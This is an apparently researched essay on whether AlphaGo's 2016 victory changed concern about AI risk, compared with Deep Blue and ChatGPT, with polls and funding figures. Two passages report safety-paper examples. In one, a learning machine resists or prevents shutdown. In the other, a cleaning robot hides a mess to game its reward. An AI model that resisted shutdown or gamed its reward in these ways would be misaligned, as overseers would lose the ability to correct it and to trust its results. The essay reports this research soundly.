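Brockman testified that Musk was "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis. He recalled that Musk's first question at a dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil. In a 2016 email quoted in Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, Musk compared DeepMind to a team in the Super Bowl and OpenAI to one in the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies play on a toy football field. He also described a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding as "extremely alarming". Without a full date, the email could come from before or after the Seoul match, but the alarm he describes in it dates from a private conversation in 2015 or earlier.

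These witnesses had reasons to remember the past selectively. Musk's case depended on OpenAI having begun as a charity meant to protect humanity, while OpenAI's side gained from making him look obsessed with control. Their old emails are better evidence, because they wrote them before there was anything to sue over. But the emails show only what Musk feared about DeepMind. Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher there at the time, called most of the emails' claims about the company "absolute rubbish" (quoted in The Decoder, *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024)).

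Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had no such stake in AlphaGo. Asked before the trial why Microsoft had followed DeepMind, he cited the promise of deep neural networks in fields like language translation. He also mentioned AlphaGo, but said he forgot when it had happened.

The trial did not resolve the question of motives. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk said he would appeal.

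### DeepMind's own safety work

AlphaGo's win led some people at DeepMind to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, sooner than they had before. Kulkarni, a researcher interviewed for Big Technology's *Can Demis Hassabis Save Google?*, remembers it as "the moment where people were like, okay, AGI is coming now". Hassabis calls it a "huge milestone" in a 20-year plan that DeepMind had followed from the start. Both were looking back years later, when AlphaGo had become a celebrated part of the company's history, but their accounts are still the clearest evidence that the win made anyone inside a laboratory expect AGI sooner.

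DeepMind's founders were concerned about AI risk long before AlphaGo's victory. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered disease. All three founders helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. In an interview during the Seoul match, Hassabis talked mostly about what AlphaGo's methods might do for health care, robots and phone assistants. He had been blunter about danger in his private email to Musk two months earlier, so his public remarks that week are a poor guide to how worried he was.

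DeepMind's first well-known safety paper appeared in June 2016. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute studied what happens when people interrupt a machine that learns from rewards. Their example is a robot that can either sort boxes indoors or carry them in from outside. If people shut it down whenever it rains, it earns less outside and may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A cleverer machine might learn to prevent the shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one common learning method, Q-learning, already avoids this bias in the long run, and showed how to adjust another method to avoid it too. A conference had peer-reviewed the paper before June, so they had probably done most of the work before AlphaGo played Lee.

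Later in 2016 DeepMind hired Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike to work on safety. They made up a good part of its small safety staff at the end of the year. The timing fits the capability explanation, because a company that suddenly thinks human-level AI is coming has good reason to hire safety researchers. But Krakovna had co-founded FLI and Leike came from the Future of Humanity Institute, so both were interested in the subject before AlphaGo's victory. The date when DeepMind decided to build a safety team doesn't seem to be public. Its founders had worried about AI for years, so it would probably have hired safety researchers at some point anyway. AlphaGo could have brought this forward by making the work seem more urgent, or by giving DeepMind more standing inside Google when it asked for staff.

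### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

On 21 June 2016, three months after the match, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became one of the field's best-known papers. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's other main AI group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley.

They wrote about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate five ways a learning system can go wrong:

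- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
- It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- It has to guess which stray objects matter to their owner, because it can't keep asking.
- It tries out a new mopping technique on an electrical outlet.
- It uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

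"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" begins its introduction by listing Go with computer vision, video games and self-driving cars as areas of rapid recent progress. AlphaGo helped Amodei and his co-authors explain why the subject was timely, but they could have made the case just as well with the other three examples.

Most of what led to the paper happened in 2015. Amodei had reviewed proposals for FLI's grant round, and an FLI grant supported Christiano's share of the work. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were also Karnofsky's technical advisers. The paper's robot example also had a precursor, the vacuum cleaner in the research agenda attached to the Puerto Rico letter.

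When Google announced the paper, Olah wrote that AI's possible dangers had received a lot of public attention, but most of the discussion had been hypothetical and speculative. The six wanted to connect that discussion to real machine learning research. They were responding to the 2014–2015 wave of public attention, and their aim was close to what the researchers at the December 2014 banquet had decided to do.

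A defender of the capability explanation could reply that nobody could have written such a paper in 2005, when few learning systems were good enough to cheat in interesting ways. This seems right, since problems like reward cheating are much easier to study once there are programs that learn games by chasing a score. But DeepMind already had such a program in 2013, its Atari player. AlphaGo added little because it was rewarded for winning at Go and could get that reward only by winning.

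### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, which they set up to study good practice in AI and explain the technology to the public. Its subjects included fairness, privacy, transparency, effects on jobs, and the reliability and security of AI systems. Little of this is about AI risk, and the companies didn't create the partnership mainly to pay for research, so it would add almost nothing to a count of safety funding.

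The argument for a link to AlphaGo is that DeepMind had just made its owner the most visible AI company in the world, and companies in that position like to show that they are responsible. But companies had the same motive before the match, because newspapers had since 2014 been quoting Musk's and Hawking's warnings that AI could end humanity. Facebook, IBM and Microsoft also had their own reasons to want a calmer discussion.

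The first two chairs were DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, both organisers of the Puerto Rico conference. Horvitz had already dismissed the idea of great risks from AI, so his role suggests that large companies could organise to address the problems of AI without becoming more afraid of catastrophe.

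## Deep Blue and ChatGPT as comparisons

Musk, Karnofsky and DeepMind's founders all worried about AI risk before AlphaGo beat a professional, so their behaviour in 2016 can't show how people who weren't already worried react to news of AI progress. Two other results reached the public under very different conditions. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, before anyone had founded an organisation to work on AI risk. Dozens of organisations were working on AI risk by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with an internet connection could try.

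### Chess in 1997

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in New York on 11 May 1997. Like AlphaGo's match in Seoul, the match was front-page news around the world. *Newsweek* had put Kasparov on its cover before it began, with the headline "The Brain's Last Stand". Much of the coverage was about human pride and Kasparov's suspicion that a person had helped the machine.

No safety funding seems to have followed Deep Blue's 1997 win. The *Timeline of AI safety* has no entry for that year, although its compilers tried to cover important pre-2000 speculation about AI as fully as they could. The next entries are books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, both optimistic about machines surpassing people. No prominent technologist published a famous warning until April 2000, when Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems did, and he traced his unease to meeting Kurzweil, not to chess. MIRI, the first safety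 organisation, opened that July, more than three years after the match. Its founders' stated purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

The arguments for concern about AI were available before Deep Blue's victory. In a book published in 1979, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described how hard it would be to control machines smarter than people and to align their goals with ours. Fredkin also offered $100,000 to the makers of the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion, which Deep Blue's builders collected in 1997. The win still led to no campaign about AI risk.

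The ideas explanation easily accounts for this, since nobody had organised the arguments into a book, a conference or a list of projects. The capability explanation does too, because experts learned little about AI in general from Deep Blue. Chess programs had been improving for decades, and Kasparov had already lost one game to the machine in 1996. Deep Blue's hand-written scoring formula also belonged to an older tradition of AI, which the Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* contrasts with the machine learning behind AlphaGo. A researcher Conn quoted in January 2016 thought AlphaGo was the more significant advance in AI, although Deep Blue still ranked higher on performance because it had beaten the world's best player.

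Deep Blue's victory therefore rules out only the simplest version of the capability explanation, that any famous win by a machine over a human frightens people into action.

### The people AlphaGo had not moved

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users two months later. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023.

Polls moved much more after ChatGPT's release than in the years after AlphaGo. The share of Britons who told YouGov that AI was among the most likely causes of human extinction rose two points between 2016 and early 2022, and was another 10 points higher in 2023. In November 2021, 37 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was 38 percent in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52 percent in August 2023. Pew's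 question also covers worries about jobs and privacy. By August 2023 people had read months of public warnings as well as used ChatGPT, so the program's effect can't be separated from that of the warnings.

Researchers' timelines shortened too. AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 and again in the autumn of 2023. The median date for an even chance of human-level AI hardly changed in the six years after AlphaGo, but between the 2022 and 2023 surveys it moved 13 years earlier, from about 2060 to 2047. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent.

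*Diary of a Doomer* records that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous AI researchers, both played down the danger from AI when *Superintelligence* came out. By 2016 Bengio thought the concern was valid but that there were more pressing problems. In May 2023 Hinton left Google and told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. That July, Bengio told US senators that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him. He had thought human-level AI might be decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades.

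The cases of Hinton and Bengio count against the saturation reply. Both had signed the 2015 open letter and had known the arguments for years, so strong capability news might have won them over in 2016. They could still be persuaded, since both changed their minds in 2023, but AlphaGo had not been enough. Their cases also weaken the purest form of the ideas explanation, because years of exposure to the arguments had not persuaded them either.

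ChatGPT's design probably wasn't what impressed researchers. OpenAI had been selling access to a similar but weaker model, GPT-3, since 2020. GPT-4 was harder to dismiss than ChatGPT, which Yann LeCun said in January 2023 was not particularly innovative.

### Two statements, a summit and the first safety institutes

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 had been released eight days earlier, and there is little doubt that its release prompted the timing. But FLI had also organised the 2015 letter, and it could act within days because of that experience. Musk, Russell and Bengio signed both letters. The 2015 letter had 8,600 signatures after a year, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), while the 2023 letter collected more than 30,000.

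On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It named no AI system. Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Altman were among those who signed. Many of the signatories had also signed a 2015 letter that avoided the word "extinction". Hinton and Bengio had explained what changed their minds. ChatGPT more likely changed what Hassabis and Altman were willing to say in public than what they believed, since both had worried about catastrophe before the Seoul match.

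The British government moved next, announcing £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023. Ministers presented it partly as a way to help Britain build and adopt the technology, which is closer to South Korea's reaction to AlphaGo than to a safety programme. In June they put it under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Eight days after the extinction statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. It was held at Bletchley Park that November, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a joint declaration there. By then the taskforce had become the UK AI Safety Institute. The United States also set up a safety institute.

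Within about six months, money that began partly as industrial policy had become safety funding. It helped that people with a worked-out view of the danger were available to run the taskforce, which South Korea had lacked in 2016, and that groups such as ARC Evals, founded in 2022, were already testing models for dangerous abilities. None of these groups was a response to ChatGPT, but without them the British money might have gone entirely into computers and start-ups.

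AI laboratories reacted to ChatGPT much as Musk had reacted to DeepMind. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis recounts that OpenAI had rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, was about to launch something similar. Mallaby writes that once consumers embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled", and Hassabis told him, "This is wartime."

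Official concern did not keep rising with AI's abilities. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American government also removed "safety" from its institute's name, although models were by then far stronger than GPT-4 had been at the time of the summit. Politics had changed, and evidently news of AI progress does not by itself determine how concerned governments are.

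### Where the money came from

Nobody publishes one consistent series for safety funding after 2017. The available figures cover different donors in different years.

| Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $40 million | Donors in the effective altruism movement |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Estimated spending on reducing AI risk |
| 2021 | About $82 million | Awards by Open Philanthropy alone |
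| February to August 2022 | About $32 million | Awards by the FTX Future Fund alone |
| 2023 | About $76 million | Open Philanthropy ($46 million) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million) |
| January 2024 to June 2026 | About $335 million, or $134 million a year | Individual grants on public record, including government money |

Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, gave less in 2023 than in 2021, partly because it books a grant lasting several years in the year it is awarded, which raised the 2021 total. The drop is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT reduced concern about AI risk. The FTX fund disappeared because the cryptocurrency exchange that paid for it went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

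Funding can also rise because donors get richer. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave $15 million to $20 million in 2021, much more than before. The *Timeline of AI safety* attributes the increase to a pledge Tallinn made in 2020 and a steep rise in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It also links several 2017 donations to MIRI to cryptocurrency gains. Someone comparing those donations with AI news might have credited them to AlphaGo.

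The clearest increase in funding after ChatGPT came from governments. Public programmes in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States account for about $309 million of the roughly $764 million in individual grants recorded since 2014, and British agencies provided three quarters of the public money. Britain's first £100 million was worth more than Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded together in 2023, though the government spread it over a longer period. Some later programmes would probably have existed without ChatGPT, since governments were already paying for AI research.

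These records also show a weakness in the AlphaGo test. Concern plainly jumped in 2023, but the private foundations' totals did not reflect it. Flat private safety funding after March 2016 would therefore have been weak evidence that nobody became more worried.

### Five differences and only three cases

| | Deep Blue, 1997 | AlphaGo, 2016 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise to experts | Small | Large in January, smaller in March | Small for ChatGPT, larger for GPT-4 |
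| Direct use by the public | None | None | About 100 million people in two months |
| Generality of the skill | One game, with a hand-written scoring formula | One game, with methods that later worked on others | Writing, programming, exams and much else |
| Organisations ready to respond | None | A handful | Dozens |
| Safety money available | None on record | About $7 million spent that year | Over $80 million awarded by one foundation in 2021 |

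Expert surprise alone is a poor explanation for public alarm. AlphaGo moved forecasts by 60 points or more in January 2016, but far less public alarm followed it than followed ChatGPT, which many specialists found unremarkable.

ChatGPT ranks highest on all four of the other differences: it was the most general system, the only one the public could use, and the one released when there were the most safety organisations and the most money. Any one of these differences, or any combination of them, could explain why it mattered more. Because the three cases fall in the same order on all four, comparing them can't show which differences were responsible.

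Direct use is the most attractive explanation, because people who had talked to ChatGPT could judge for themselves whether it was impressive, whereas they had to trust commentators about a Go match. Generality also matters. After the Seoul match, a sceptic could object, much as the White House advisers did, that AlphaGo only played Go. That objection was much less convincing against ChatGPT, which could write essays and fix computer code.

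GPT-3 partly helps to tell these apart. From 2020 it was a fairly general system that few members of the public used, when safety organisations and money were both available. Britons' fear of extinction from AI had barely changed by early 2022. Some researchers left OpenAI in late 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, though the dates don't prove that GPT-3 was the reason. This suggests that ordinary people respond to systems they can use, while specialists can respond earlier. But GPT-3 was also much weaker than GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direct use either.

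The three events aren't independent. Many of the organisations that were ready in 2022 grew out of the 2014–2015 wave, and AlphaGo may have helped a few of them recruit. Some of ChatGPT's effect is therefore due to what people had built before it.

ChatGPT makes it easier for someone who holds the capability explanation to accept a weak response in 2016. If most people react only to a general system they can try themselves, AlphaGo was the wrong kind of news. In the earlier calculation, raising the invented probability of no acceleration on the capability explanation from 0.4 to 0.6, and leaving it at 0.8 on the ideas explanation, gives:

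odds of ideas to capability = 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.3 to 1

Someone who started at even odds would then give the ideas explanation a probability of 57 percent instead of 67. However, the public had no general AI system to try in 2014, so an explanation that requires one can account for the alarm of 2023 but not for the 2014–2015 wave. Its defender must either accept that the two waves had different causes or argue that Musk and a few others close to the laboratories became alarmed without such a system.

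### What people say about AlphaGo now

The main anniversary accounts of 2026 describe AlphaGo as a turning point for AI, but none describes it as one for AI safety. Hassabis wrote on 10 March that the match "sparked the modern AI revolution", then discussed protein folding, mathematics and the prospect of AGI, but not AI risk. In an interview the next month he was more tentative, saying "Maybe, looking back on it now, it was the beginning" of the modern era (Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026)).

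Even that is open to argument. The interviewer pointed out that the transformer, the neural network design behind generative AI, came from Google Brain in 2017, not from DeepMind. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, doubts that AlphaFold or AlphaEvolve, two successes Hassabis credits to AlphaGo's approach, owe much to it. Dean does count MuZero, a more general successor, among AlphaGo's real descendants. Outside games, MuZero made a useful but modest improvement of about 4 percent to part of YouTube's video compression.

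South Korea remembered the match as a national event. The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026) describes a ceremony in Seoul on 29 April at which Lee Sedol received a plaque. Two days earlier Hassabis had met President Lee Jae-myung, who said that the defeat "shocked the entire nation" and asked whether AI might one day attack humans. Hassabis answered that controllable safety mechanisms would be "absolutely essential" as AI agents gained more autonomy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. He cited AlphaGo for a different point, that machines could learn on their own. The president then asked DeepMind to join a planned global AI hub, so South Korea still combines fear of AI with investment in it, as it did in 2016.

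FLI would have had the best reason to describe AlphaGo as a turning point for its cause, but in February 2016, after AlphaGo was announced in January, FLI wrote in its 2015 report that the Puerto Rico conference "started it all". After the Seoul match, FLI published the view that AlphaGo's success "did not help to ease fears of an AI takeover", but presented this as a worry to examine rather than a reason to change its plans. Open Philanthropy cited FLI's past work when it gave FLI general support that year (Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support*).

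FLI held a second large conference in January 2017, ten months after the match, at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on a set of principles for AI. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, called it a "sequel" to the Puerto Rico conference, though the timing might suggest a response to AlphaGo. FLI's own account, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), mentions growing public interest in AI as the background. AlphaGo was surely one of many things that contributed to that interest.

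The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) seems to show FLI doing far more after AlphaGo, but the figure is probably a total misprinted as an increase. The report gives an increase of 36 AI safety events over the previous year. It lists 17 conferences attended, 15 invitations to speak and 4 events that FLI helped to organise, which add up to exactly 36. The increase could equal the total only if FLI had done none of these things in 2015, the year of its Puerto Rico conference. The same page of yearly figures begins with a conference on nuclear weapons and a campaign to persuade investors to stop funding them.

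Other retrospective accounts leave out AlphaGo. Works in Progress' *AI from superintelligence to ChatGPT* describes AI risk as a niche concern in 2014 and attributes the change since then to the dramatic improvement in AI generally. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger remembers 2016 as the year machine learning researchers began to treat the subject with respect. He credits "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference, and the founding of OpenAI. The next big change he names is the arrival of large language models. Krueger attended conferences in 2016 and was well placed to notice if a Go match had changed how people answered him. But he was writing three years after GPT-4, and could easily have forgotten a small shift in 2016 after the much larger one that followed.
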